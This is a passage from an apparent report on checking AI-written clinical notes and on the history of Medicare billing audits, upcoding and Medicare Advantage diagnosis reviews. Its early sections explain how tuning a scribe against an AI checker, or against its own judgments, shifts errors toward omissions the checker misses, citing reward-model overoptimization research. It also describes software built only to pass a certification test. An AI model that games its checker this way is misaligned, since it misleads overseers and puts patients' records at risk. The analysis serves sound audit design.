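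The paired test had almost no chance of finding a significant difference. It counts only patients for whom the judge was wrong about one of the two diagnoses and right about the other. To reach the usual threshold for significance, it would need at least six such patients, all with differences in the same direction. At an error rate of 3.5 percent, the judge would make only two or three errors across 74 diagnoses. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of disagreements limits the test's power. They also found no favouritism in a larger check of whether treatments followed guidelines, where the judge and the physician agreed on 94.5 percent of 256 items.

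The judge in that study also had an easier task, because it could compare each diagnosis with a recorded answer. A clear reference leaves less room for a judge's preferences to affect its verdict, but Pombal and colleagues found that judges can be lenient even on verifiable requirements.

### Tuning a writer until it passes

A checker that starts out neutral can end up favouring the writer if developers use its verdicts to improve the writer. They may try several prompts and keep the one whose notes pass most often, have the writer draft several notes for each visit and keep the one with the highest score, or train the writer on the checker's scores. Each method rewards the writer for removing errors that the checker can detect, even when the writer replaces them with errors that the checker misses.

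Suppose a clinic's scribe makes 20 errors per 100 notes. Ten are false statements, which the checker always catches, and ten are omissions, which it always misses. A developer tries a prompt that tells the scribe to leave out anything it is unsure of. False statements fall to two and omissions rise to 20.

| | False statements (caught) | Omissions (missed) | All errors | Checker's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
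| Original prompt | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| New prompt | 2 | 20 | 22 | 91% |

With the new prompt, the notes contain more errors than before, and twice as many errors reach the patient's record. The clinic adopts the prompt because the checker's report shows an 80 percent improvement. The checker and its instructions have not changed. Real checkers are less extreme than this one, but they too are weak at detecting omissions.

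The same can happen with billing errors. In the invented diabetes visit, tuning the writer against a checker that allows reasonable inferences would favour the vaguer "continue current treatment" over a line that names metformin, and the note would still support the higher billing code.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops as the pressure increases. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Human ratings were too expensive for so many tests, so they treated one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then pushed a language model toward answers that an imitator scored highly. The imitator's score kept rising, but the true score peaked and then fell.

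When they simply generated many answers and kept the one that the imitator liked best, the change in the true score followed a simple curve:

change in true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit, and β is how quickly the imitator's flaws reduce it. The true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain is gone by d = α ÷ β. The true score could improve more when the imitator was larger or trained on more data. The true standard in these experiments was also a model, so the exact curve may not hold for human judgment or clinical notes.

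The curve suggests that modest tuning can be useful. A clinic that compares three prompts has probably not tuned enough to do much harm. But a vendor that trains a scribe on millions of scores from one checker could go past the peak, and it couldn't tell from the checker's pass rate when that had happened.

The risk grows when the same model writes and checks. Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference can then create a feedback loop in which training makes a model better by its own standards without making it better at the task. Training strengthens both the model's writing habits and its preference for those habits when it judges.

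A checker that raises too many false alarms also distorts tuning. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) found that the apparent safety benefit of a clinical prompt depended on which judge scored the answers. Two physicians reviewed answers that the main judge had rated unsafe and a second judge had rated safe. They agreed with the second judge in all 46 cases they could assess. In another sample, only about one in five of the main judge's warnings were correct. A developer who rewarded a writer for avoiding those warnings would mostly train it to avoid content that physicians do not consider unsafe.

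The usual protection is to keep one test out of the tuning. A vendor could tune its scribe against an AI checker, then have people compare a fresh sample of notes with the recordings. If the checker passes more notes but people find as many errors as before, the scribe has probably learned to make errors the checker misses. This protection weakens if the vendor keeps using results on the fresh sample to choose between versions, because it is then tuning the scribe to that sample too.

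### One owner for both systems

A company that sells the writer and runs the check can get a good result without falsifying anything. In the census of three scribes, changing only the instruction more than tripled the share of notes in which a model found errors. Whoever chooses the instruction can therefore choose from a wide range of error rates, all honestly measured. The company may also choose the test cases and decide which results to publish.

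CLEVER shows how the choice of criteria can favor a model's owner. John Snow Labs, which ran the study, had built the two medical models being tested. In the summarization task, physicians preferred the smaller model to GPT-4o on factual accuracy by 47 percent to 25 percent. They did not know which model had written which answer, but conciseness was one of only three criteria, and Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that they may have trained their models to be brief. The researchers had also worked with the physicians before, and they recommend fully independent audit teams for future studies.

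Vendors sometimes publish results that hurt them. Palm and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, evaluated a vendor's own scribe on 97 recorded visits. Physicians who did not know the source of each note reported hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the notes physicians had written from the same recordings. They rated overall quality nearly equal, at 4.20 out of 5 for the AI notes and 4.25 for the physicians' notes. Self-evaluation therefore has some value to a buyer, but a vendor with worse results could have kept them private.

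A dispute in Texas shows what can happen when only the vendor knows how it calculated a number. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a product that used AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate them.

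To be 95 percent confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs, someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. People could hardly do this by hand. If a model does it, the result depends on how many severe errors the model misses and on what its owner told it to count as severe.

The best causal evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays an auditor comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent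 teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, a pattern that is hard to explain by careless measurement. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a standard. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

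Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the new system must have caused the improvement. But they introduced all its parts together, so the trial does not show how much changing who pays the auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements. Human auditors also knew they could lose a client over an unfavourable report, a risk that a language model does not face, and nobody has run a comparable trial with model checkers.

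The company that sells the checker does have clients, and it may lose a contract if the checker rejects too many notes. The clinic that buys the checker earns less if it removes billable diagnoses. The checker's owner can also define the task to suit its own interest, as some insurers have done with reviews that add diagnoses but never remove them. Changing the model would not fix any of these problems. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be to have someone other than the clinic or the scribe's vendor choose the checker, pay the same fee whether notes pass or fail, and recheck a random sample of notes against the recordings.

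## Hospital billing audits since 1983

Until October 1983, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for the reasonable cost of each patient's care. It then began paying a fixed amount per patient, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), and let hospitals keep whatever they did not spend. This gave hospitals a direct financial reason to prefer one diagnosis code over another. The codes used to assign patients to groups came from a system for compiling disease statistics, where a doubtful choice between two codes made little difference. By 1985, such choices helped determine $27 billion a year in payments.

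Each DRG has a weight that reflects how costly its patients usually are:

payment for a stay = hospital's base rate × DRG weight

Even the order of two correct diagnoses can change the weight. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, which investigates fraud and waste in Medicare and the department's other programs, published the *National DRG Validation Study* in 1988. The study gives the example of a patient with chronic lung disease who is admitted for acute bronchitis. The rules require the hospital to list the reason for admission first, which gave this stay a weight of 0.7996. Listing the lung disease first gave a weight of 1.0412, which paid 30 percent more money for the same care.

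The physician Donald Simborg warned in 1981 that hospitals might shift their reported mix of patients toward better-paid groups, which he called "DRG creep". *Prospective payment systems and discretionary coding*, a study of English mental health providers, describes forms ranging from falsifying records, which is fraud, to choosing treatments that put a patient in a better-paid group. Some forms are legal. For example, if two diagnoses equally explain a Medicare patient's admission, the hospital may list the better-paid one first.

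### Recoding charts without seeing the bill

To measure creep, the inspector general's office drew a random sample of 239 hospitals and up to 30 Medicare stays from each, all between October 1984 and March 1985, and obtained 7,050 charts. Clerks taped over the hospital's codes so that a trained coder could code each chart without seeing them. Medicare's software then converted the new codes into a DRG. If this differed from the DRG that Medicare had paid for, a physician who did not know the assigned codes reviewed the chart.

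Hiding the codes matters because people easily agree with an answer they have already seen, as the clinicians who checked the census of AI scribes may have done. The coders also had instructions to ignore marginal problems and honest differences of judgment, so their count was probably conservative.

The coders found that 20.8 percent of stays had been assigned the wrong DRG, and 61.7 percent of those errors had raised the hospital's payment. The inspector general estimated the net overpayment at 1.3 percent of the sample's payments and projected a national cost of $308 million a year. In a journal article on the study, Hsia, Krushat and Fagan reported that the errors had raised the average hospital's case-mix index, the average DRG weight of its stays, by 1.9 percent.

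Physicians' choices accounted for 48 percent of the errors. Typically, the physician had named a main diagnosis that the chart did not support, and the hospital's coders had accepted it. Another 27 percent came from listing diagnoses or codes in the wrong order, and 12 percent from choosing the wrong code for a correct diagnosis. Some hospitals coded from the chart's cover sheet alone, so nobody compared the physician's summary with the rest of the record before the hospital sent the bill.

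### What the direction of errors can show

Coders who make careless errors, such as misreading "empyema" as "emphysema," aren't thinking about revenue, so their errors should not favor anyone in particular. If each of the 1,374 errors in the sample had been as likely to lower the payment as to raise it, the share favoring hospitals would almost always have fallen between 47 and 53 percent.

An even split is the wrong benchmark if most patients belong in the lowest-paying group for their condition, because most mistakes will then move them to a higher-paying one, whatever the coder's motives. Studies from before coding affected payment offer a better comparison. They found higher error rates than the 1988 report did, but their errors did not significantly favor the hospitals, while a larger share of the errors in the 1988 report did.

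Small hospitals had the wrong DRG in 23.6 percent of stays, significantly more than larger hospitals, but their errors were no more likely to raise payment. The inspector general suggested that small hospitals lacked experienced coders and good software, which would explain their higher error rate without any difference in motive.

When coding errors mostly raise payment, the pattern suggests that money influenced the coding, but it does not prove that anyone intended to cheat. Suppose a hospital's coders make 100 honest errors that raise payment and 100 that lower it. An add-only review, which looks for missing billable diagnoses but leaves unsupported ones in place, then corrects 38 of the errors that lowered payment. Of the 162 errors that remain, 100, or 61.7 percent, favor the hospital. This is the same share as in the 1985 sample, though nobody has knowingly written a false code.

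The inspector general's staff did not investigate motives, but wrote that the tilt might confirm that some hospitals were coding to increase payment. Researchers still disagree about whether the word "upcoding" implies intent. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes the research organization RAND's definition of upcoding as coding a patient as more complex than the coder would if complexity did not affect payment. That definition does not specify intent, so it covers both a fraudster and a hospital that corrects only the errors that cost it money. Partly because definitions and methods differ, estimates of upcoding's cost vary widely, as Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024) point out in *Upcoding in medicare*.

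By 1988, billing errors no longer seemed to favor hospitals. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update*, published in 1992, coders repeated the earlier review on 2,451 charts from 1988. They found the wrong DRG in 14.7 percent of stays, compared with 18.4 percent in 1985 after an adjustment to make the samples comparable. Only 50.7 percent of the errors favored the hospital, and overpayments and underpayments came to roughly $2.6 billion each.

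But the even split combined two opposite tilts:

| Source of the error | Number of errors | Share that raised payment |
|---|---|---|
| Physician named the wrong diagnosis or procedure | 227 | 43.2% |
| Hospital listed diagnoses in the wrong order | 96 | 66.7% |
| All errors, including other types | 361 | 50.7% |

The inspector general suggested that physicians had become cautious because they had to sign a statement that their diagnoses were correct. Billing staff signed no such statement and may have identified more closely with the hospital's finances. The study did not test these explanations, but its figures show why auditors should check the direction of errors separately at each step. A clinic that uses AI could likewise have a scribe that tends to leave out billable work and coding software that tends to overstate it, and their errors could cancel out in the total.

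### Sicker patients or different coding

Medicare also wanted to know why its payments per stay kept rising. The average DRG weight rose from 1.13 in 1984 to 1.36 in 1996, and by 2002 each increase of 1 percent cost about $930 million a year. Some of the growth was legitimate, because hospitals had begun treating milder cases without admitting them, so the patients they admitted were sicker on average, and coders had begun recording real conditions they used to leave out.

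The new payment system immediately affected records. Carter and Ginsburg (1985), in *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, attributed 6.2 percentage points of an early 8.4 percent rise in the index to changes in documentation and coding, and only 2.1 points to changes in medical practice. They could not yet tell whether this was a one-time adjustment or the start of continuing inflation.

To separate illness from coding in later years, researchers had the same kind of expert coders recode charts from two different years. If hospitals' coding habits change but their patients do not, the billed index will rise and the recoded index will stay flat. The part of the increase due to coding is therefore

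coding change = rise in the billed index − rise in the recoded index

Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index*, applied this approach to 7,887 charts from 1986 and 1987. They found that about two-thirds of the increase in the index came from patients who were more complex. Most of the rest came from more complete coding, and some from changes to the software that assigns DRGs. They concluded that most of the extra $1 billion Medicare paid was justified. The index rose by about 3.3 percent the following year, at a cost of $1.5 billion, and Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991), in *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, attributed only half of that rise to patients' needs.

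In their 1990 study, Carter and colleagues mostly attributed the remaining third to more complete coding, which is not the same as false coding. The economist Leemore Dafny, summarizing the study later, described that third as upcoding and noted that the estimate has a large margin of error.

Other economists looked for coding patterns that patients' illnesses could not easily explain. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (2001, final version 2004), Silverman and Skinner studied pneumonia and respiratory infections. Doctors often find the two hard to tell apart, but Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

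Patients at converting hospitals may also have changed, but they are unlikely to have become so much sicker, especially as death rates for these conditions were falling. The share in the most expensive group dropped after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity made the practice riskier. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *DRG 79 Validation Study Update* (1993) had already found that 18.4 percent of 74 respiratory-infection charts in this group from 1985 had the wrong DRG, at a projected cost to Medicare of $28.4 million.

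The strongest evidence that payment changes coding comes from a 1988 rule change. Many conditions had a pair of DRGs, with the higher-paying one reserved for patients who had complications or were over 69. Medicare removed age from the definitions because older patients without complications cost little more to treat than younger ones. When it then recalculated the weights, the weight of the higher-paying group rose by an average of 11.3 percent and that of the lower-paying group fell by an average of 6.2 percent. As a result, recording a complication became worth about $875 more on average at 2001 rates, though the increase varied considerably by condition.

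*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2003) used this variation to test whether payment, and not only patients' health, affected how often hospitals recorded complications. The share of patients with a recorded complication fell less, or rose more, in the conditions where the reward for recording one had grown most. Dafny estimated that this cost Medicare between $330 million and $425 million a year, at 2000 spending levels. Hospitals did not admit more patients with the better-paid conditions and, except in elective care, there was little sign that they treated these patients more intensively. The version published in 2005 reached the same conclusions about coding and admissions.

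The response was strongest in for-profit hospitals. By 1991, the share of their Medicare patients under 70 with a recorded complication had risen by 18 percentage points, compared with about 13 points at other hospitals. Some of the added complications were probably real, but the billing data cannot show which ones, or why hospitals recorded more of them. Dafny cites a former manager at Columbia/HCA, then the largest for-profit chain, who said that hospital managers earned rewards for moving patients into the "with complications" groups.

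Medicare recovered more than the estimated cost of this upcoding. Its own mistakes in recalculating the weights had also raised payments, and from 1990 it compensated by cutting every DRG weight by 1.22 percent, which saved $1.13 billion a year. Hospitals that had coded accurately lost money because, as Dafny points out, the cut applied equally to every hospital, although only some had gained from upcoding.

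### When software helps write the chart

Recoding works only if the chart is a reasonably accurate account of the stay. In the 1980s, auditors had reason to trust much of the chart because different people wrote its parts for different reasons. The 1988 report describes how a reviewer might question a diagnosis of acute pancreatitis. The patient was probably in the hospital for something else if they never complained of pain, had a normal blood level of the enzyme amylase, and had no pain medication ordered. Staff recorded those details to treat the patient, largely independently of the billing code.

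Electronic health records weakened that separation. A 2009 law promised payments to hospitals and clinicians that adopted them, and the government later spent more than $22.5 billion. The new systems made it very easy for clinicians to produce text that supported a higher bill. "Cloning" means copying text from one part of a record, or from another patient's record, into a new note. "Overdocumentation" means adding false or irrelevant text that makes a higher-paying service look justified. Some software could generate a long passage when a clinician clicked one checkbox. At the time, the history and physical examination counted toward the visit level, so a template that filled in a normal examination could raise the payment for an office visit even if the clinician had not examined the patient.

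In September 2012, *The New York Times* linked part of the recent growth in health costs to electronic records. Two days later, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius and Attorney General Eric Holder wrote to the heads of five hospital and medical school associations. According to JD Supra's *HHS and DOJ Issue Stern Warning Letter*, they warned of "troubling indications" that providers were using the records to obtain money they were not owed. They objected specifically to cloned notes, told hospitals to verify each patient's information individually, and promised more reviews of visit codes. They gave no estimate of how common cloning was.

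The American Hospital Association replied that nobody should tolerate cloning or upcoding, but it questioned any suggestion that more accurate documentation and coding amounts to fraud. It repeated that point in a second letter that November. Both positions are reasonable, because a template can produce the same words whether or not the examination happened.

### Audit logs as evidence

Unlike paper charts, electronic records have an audit log that shows who opened or changed a record, and when. The log may also show whether the user typed, dictated or pasted the text. An auditor could use it to find that a doctor had pasted an examination from last year's note, or that someone had added a diagnosis after the insurer asked for the chart.

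Few hospitals were using logs this way. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) surveyed 864 hospitals that had received the new incentive payments, and 95 percent responded. Nearly all the hospitals kept their logs running at all times, but only 44 percent had logs that recorded how text entered the chart. When someone copied text, 49 percent of the logs recorded its original author, date and time. Forty-four percent of the hospitals could delete their logs, and 33 percent could switch them off, though they said only certain users, such as system administrators, could do so. Investigators also visited eight hospitals, all of which checked their logs for privacy breaches, such as staff looking up a celebrity's records, but not for fraud.

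Only 24 percent of the hospitals had a policy on copying and pasting, and 61 percent of those policies made the person pasting the text responsible for its accuracy. Many hospitals could do little more, since 51 percent said they could not restrict or otherwise customize the feature. These figures show weak safeguards but do not measure fraud. The hospitals reported the figures themselves, without independent verification. Only 4 percent had fully moved doctors' progress notes, where copying is most useful, into electronic form.

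The inspector general's benchmark safeguards came from a panel of experts convened for the government several years earlier. One safeguard was that the software should not prompt a clinician to add documentation, but could warn of a mismatch between the note and the code. The software could then have flagged codes that were too high for the note as well as codes that were too low. A system that prompts only for missing text performs an add-only review while the note is still being written.

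Medicare's own auditors had made few changes for electronic records. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) presents answers from the 18 contractors that paid Medicare claims, recovered improper payments or investigated fraud. Only four did extra review when a record was electronic, and only three used audit logs. One of the three checked the log to confirm that the provider had not changed the record after the date of care.

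All six fraud contractors said they could identify copied text in paper records, but only three said they could do so in electronic records, where handwriting and other clues to a note's authorship had disappeared. An auditor also has to compare several notes to notice copying, and most contractors reviewed claims one at a time. None of the six fraud contractors had received guidance from CMS on the problem. CMS agreed to provide some, but only partly accepted a recommendation to have its contractors use audit logs.

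Auditors can use a log to establish where a sentence came from, such as whether it was pasted or typed, but not whether it is true. In the invented diabetes visit, a log might show that the scribe wrote the line about metformin and that the doctor signed the note 20 seconds after opening it. That would be a good reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove that the line was false.

### Whether electronic records raised hospital bills

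*No Evidence Found That Hospitals Are Using New Electronic Health Records To Increase Medicare Reimbursements* (2014), by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, is the most direct test of whether electronic records increase hospitals' billing to Medicare. It compared hospitals that had recently adopted electronic records with similar hospitals that had not, and found that billing grew at about the same rate in both groups. This counts against the idea that hospitals were adopting the software mainly to inflate bills. Without the comparison group, the rise in adopters' billing could have looked like an effect of the software.

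The result does not show whether cloned notes were accurate. Hospitals already employed professional coders for inpatient stays, so the software may have added little there, while templates could have had more effect on payments for individual visits. A few hospitals could also have abused the feature without noticeably changing the average. Some other economists have reported evidence that electronic records led some hospitals to inflate their bills, while others have reported evidence that the records mainly made it cheaper to code conditions patients really had.

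A later case raised doubts about the software itself. In 2017, eClinicalWorks, a large vendor of electronic records, agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims by the Justice Department. Clinicians could qualify for the government's incentive payments only if their software passed a certification test, which required it to be able to use a standard set of drug codes. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had programmed in only the codes the test called for, so the software passed without being able to use the full set. It also alleged that the audit log did not accurately record what users did.

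The company settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the case concerned incentive payments, not inflated diagnoses. But if the allegations were true, an auditor could have relied on a certified log that was missing the actions under investigation. The alleged conduct was also an extreme form of tuning a writer to its checker. The vendor knew in advance which drugs the testers would ask about, so it did not need to influence them. Testers could have made such tuning much harder by drawing a fresh sample of drugs each time.

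The question of whether patients were getting sicker came up again in 2021, when the inspector general reported that the number of Medicare hospital stays billed at the highest severity level had risen by almost 20 percent between fiscal years 2014 and 2019. The average length of those stays fell, which one would not expect if patients were getting sicker. More than half of the stays reached that level because of a single diagnosis, so one doubtful entry could have changed the payment.

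Shorter stays may also reflect better treatment. The Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit hospitals, argues that severity is rising because healthier patients increasingly receive outpatient care, leaving the more complex cases in hospital beds. The inspector general analyzed claims without recoding the charts, so the 2021 figures cannot show how much of the growth was justified. Blind recoding would find diagnoses that the charts do not support. But if software had also written an unsupported diagnosis into the chart, auditors could find it only by comparing it with test results, medication orders and other entries that the software did not generate.

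## Diagnosis audits in Medicare Advantage

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer every month for each member, whether or not the member sees a doctor, and the amount depends partly on the member's recorded diagnoses. An insurer can therefore raise its income by finding diagnoses in old charts, without anyone treating the patient. The government's main check is Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV), an audit in which trained coders look for a medical record that supports each diagnosis in a sample.

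### How a diagnosis raises the payment

CMS gives each member a risk score based on age, sex and a few other facts, plus a fixed weight for each risk-adjusting diagnosis (HCC). In simplified form,

monthly payment = county rate × risk score

The county rate comes from the insurer's bid to cover an average member in that county. If the rate is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis adds 0.2 to the score, the insurer receives another $2,400 a year. When a patient has two forms of the same disease, usually only the more severe one counts toward the score.

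Visits in one year determine the payment for the next. A diagnosis recorded in 2023 raises the payment for 2024, but if nobody records it again in 2024, the extra money stops in 2025, even if the disease is incurable. Insurers therefore have a good reason to make sure doctors record chronic illnesses every year, but also a temptation to record too many.

Traditional Medicare gives most doctors little reward for listing diagnoses. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates that Medicare Advantage members have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. Because nobody can be in both programs at once, the paper compares changes across counties. Where more residents joined Medicare Advantage, the county's average score rose, though joining was unlikely to have made residents sicker. The gap measures coding intensity, and part of it consists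 of real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare did not list.

CMS compensates by cutting all Medicare Advantage risk scores by 5.9 percent, the smallest cut the law allows. The cut is the same whether or not an insurer codes accurately, as the 1990 cut to hospital payments was for hospitals.

### Reviews that only add diagnoses

Insurers get most diagnoses from the records that clinicians submit for each visit. They can also run chart reviews, in which coders or software search members' charts for diagnoses missing from those records. CMS's *Payment Year 2018 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2025) divides chart reviews into linked ones, which identify the visit a diagnosis came from, and unlinked ones, which do not.

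A chart review could also look for diagnoses that the insurer has submitted but the chart does not support. An add-only review does not look for these, so it may make the total payment less accurate even if every diagnosis it adds is correct.

Suppose an insurer has failed to report 60 real diagnoses and has reported 60 that no chart supports, each worth $2,400 a year. The errors cancel out, so the total payment is right. If an add-only review, which looks only for missing diagnoses, finds all 60, the annual payment rises by $144,000, all of it overpayment. A quality check of the reviewers' work would find no mistakes, because their task did not include looking for unsupported diagnoses.

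The refund rules make a two-way review less attractive to insurers. An insurer must report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, according to CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026), so a two-way review finds money the insurer owes as well as money it is due. An insurer that deliberately avoids looking takes a risk, since the False Claims Act covers reckless disregard of the truth, but the government would have to prove what the insurer knew or ignored.

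The HHS Office of Inspector General found in *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns* (2019) that more than 99 percent of the chart reviews it examined added diagnoses. Diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews, and in no record of a visit or other service, led to an estimated $6.7 billion in payments for 2017. The office analyzed insurers' data without reading the charts, so it could not tell how many of the diagnoses were false. A doctor may have treated the illness but left it off the visit record, nobody may have treated it, or the patient may never have had it.

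The cost of chart reviews has probably grown. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, put it at $24 billion for 2023, according to Healthcare Dive. In January 2026, CMS proposed that diagnoses not linked to care should no longer raise payments. Its actuaries expected the change to save more than $7 billion in 2027. In Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Proposal Seeks to Limit Insurer Tactic, Extra Payments*, a health economist predicted that smaller insurers would probably gain from it. A link would show that a visit took place, but not that the diagnosis was right.

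### Two settlements and a warning about prompts

Kaiser Permanente runs both a health plan and the medical groups that treat its members. In January 2026, its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that they had submitted invalid diagnosis codes (HHS OIG, *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, 2026). It was the largest Medicare Advantage fraud settlement to date, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*.

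The Justice Department alleged that from 2009 to 2018, Kaiser pressed physicians to add diagnoses to patients' records well after their visits. Physicians allegedly added about half a million diagnoses, which led to around $1 billion in extra payments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente to pay $556M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud claims*. Two former employees who had brought whistleblower cases will receive $95 million of the $556 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to $556 Million False Claims Settlement* (2026). Kaiser said the agreement "contains no admission of wrongdoing" and concerns past documentation practices, according to Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026).

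The alleged conduct would be hard for a coder to detect because it changed the record. A coder who compared the code with the amended note would find the diagnosis there, but an audit log might show that the physician had added the diagnosis months after the visit.

Aetna's $117.7 million settlement in 2026 mostly concerned an add-only review. The Justice Department alleged that Aetna used chart reviews for payment year 2015 to add new diagnoses, but did not withdraw diagnoses it had already submitted that the reviews failed to support. If so, Aetna already had the evidence to correct errors in both directions and acted only on the part that increased its revenue. The settlement did not determine whether Aetna was liable.

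AI can move an add-only review to before the doctor signs the note. In February 2026, the inspector general's compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage named AI-generated prompts as a concern. Such a prompt might list signs of kidney disease in a patient's old test results and suggest that the doctor consider recording it. This could remind a busy doctor of a real illness. But if the doctor accepts a bad prompt, the diagnosis goes into the signed note, which an auditor will later treat as evidence.

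### How much Medicare overpays

Estimates of excess payments differ widely because they measure different things. *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), a memo from the acting head of the CMS group responsible for the audits, cites federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses may cause about $17 billion in overpayments a year. MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage payments for 2026 are about $76 billion, or 14 percent, higher than the same members would cost in traditional Medicare.

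MedPAC's figure includes extra payments for illnesses that patients have but doctors in traditional Medicare would not have listed. It also includes the effect of healthier people choosing private plans, whose members often cost less than their risk scores predict. Diagnosis audits cannot recover either amount, so even an audit that found every unsupported diagnosis would leave most of MedPAC's gap in place.

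Audits of individual insurers give firmer numbers, but for much smaller groups. According to Ferraina, completed RADV audits for payment years 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates of 5 to 8 percent. In September 2026, the inspector general published audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin that found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Two plans are too few to estimate overpayments across the whole program.

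### What a RADV audit tests

Each RADV audit covers one contract, an agreement under which an insurer runs one or more plans. CMS first identifies members with at least one risk-adjusting diagnosis, then uses two models to predict whose risk scores an audit would lower most. For the 2024 audits, members are eligible only if at least one model ranks them in the top quarter nationally. CMS then randomly selects 35, 50, 100 or 200 of the contract's eligible members, with larger samples for contracts that have more of them.

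This selection uses the coders' time well, but the resulting error rate does not apply to members outside the eligible group. For some of the 2018 audits, CMS instead sampled from members whose risk-adjusting diagnoses had all come from chart reviews. Those audits directly tested a source that only adds diagnoses.

The insurer then has about five months to find records. For each member, it may send up to two records per audited HCC, but one valid record is enough to support it. A valid record must be legible and signed, and it must come from a face-to-face visit with an eligible clinician in the right year. Some video visits count as face-to-face. If an outpatient record lacks a signature, the clinician can later sign a form taking responsibility for it. Under the 2018 instructions, a laboratory report on its own is not valid.

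A certified coder reads each valid record and lists the diagnoses it supports under the official coding rules. If the record doesn't support an HCC that the insurer submitted it to support, a second coder reviews it. If the two coders disagree, a third reviews it. In the 2018 audits, a physician did the third review.

This procedure protects insurers from mistaken rejections better than it protects Medicare from mistaken approvals, because a record the first coder accepts gets no further review. If each coder were wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the third coder's decision were final, the process would wrongly reject about 2 percent of supported diagnoses and wrongly confirm about 11 percent of unsupported ones. If the insurer sent two records for an unsupported diagnosis, the chance that at least one passed would rise to about 21 percent.

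A much larger gap remains even if the coders make no mistakes, because they check only that the code matches the note, and the note may be wrong about the patient. Suppose a patient mentions that her sister has heart failure, the scribe lists it as the patient's own diagnosis, and the doctor signs the note. The coder will find a valid record with a clear diagnosis and correctly confirm the HCC under the audit's rules. Other notes from that year may show a healthy heart, but the insurer chooses which records to send, so the coder may never see them. In the blind recoding of hospital charts, by contrast, the coder had the chart for the whole stay.

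The invented diabetes visit would also pass the audit, but it would do less harm. The patient does have diabetes, so the false line about this doctor's treatment would support a true diagnosis. The payment based on the risk score would be correct, even though the same line would justify too high a visit level.

RADV also somewhat favors the government. If coders find an HCC that the insurer never submitted, it can reduce an overpayment only if it belongs to the same disease hierarchy as one of the audited HCCs. An audit never results in an extra payment to the insurer, because CMS says this would let insurers get around the deadline for submitting diagnoses. These rules are reasonable for recovering overpayments, but they mean that an audit's net result doesn't measure the overall accuracy of an insurer's coding.

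### From a sample to a bill

CMS can either collect just the overpayments found in the sample or extrapolate from the sample to estimate the overpayment for all eligible members. CMS calculates changes in risk scores and converts them to dollars at the end, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in dollars.

Suppose CMS samples 200 of 40,000 eligible members and finds an average overpayment of $310. Another random sample would have given a somewhat different average. The standard error, a measure of how much the average typically varies between samples, is $60. The lower limit of a two-sided 90 percent confidence interval is then

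lower limit = average − 1.645 × standard error = $310 − 1.645 × $60 = about $211

| Amount the agency collects | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments in the sample only | 200 × $310 | $62,000 |
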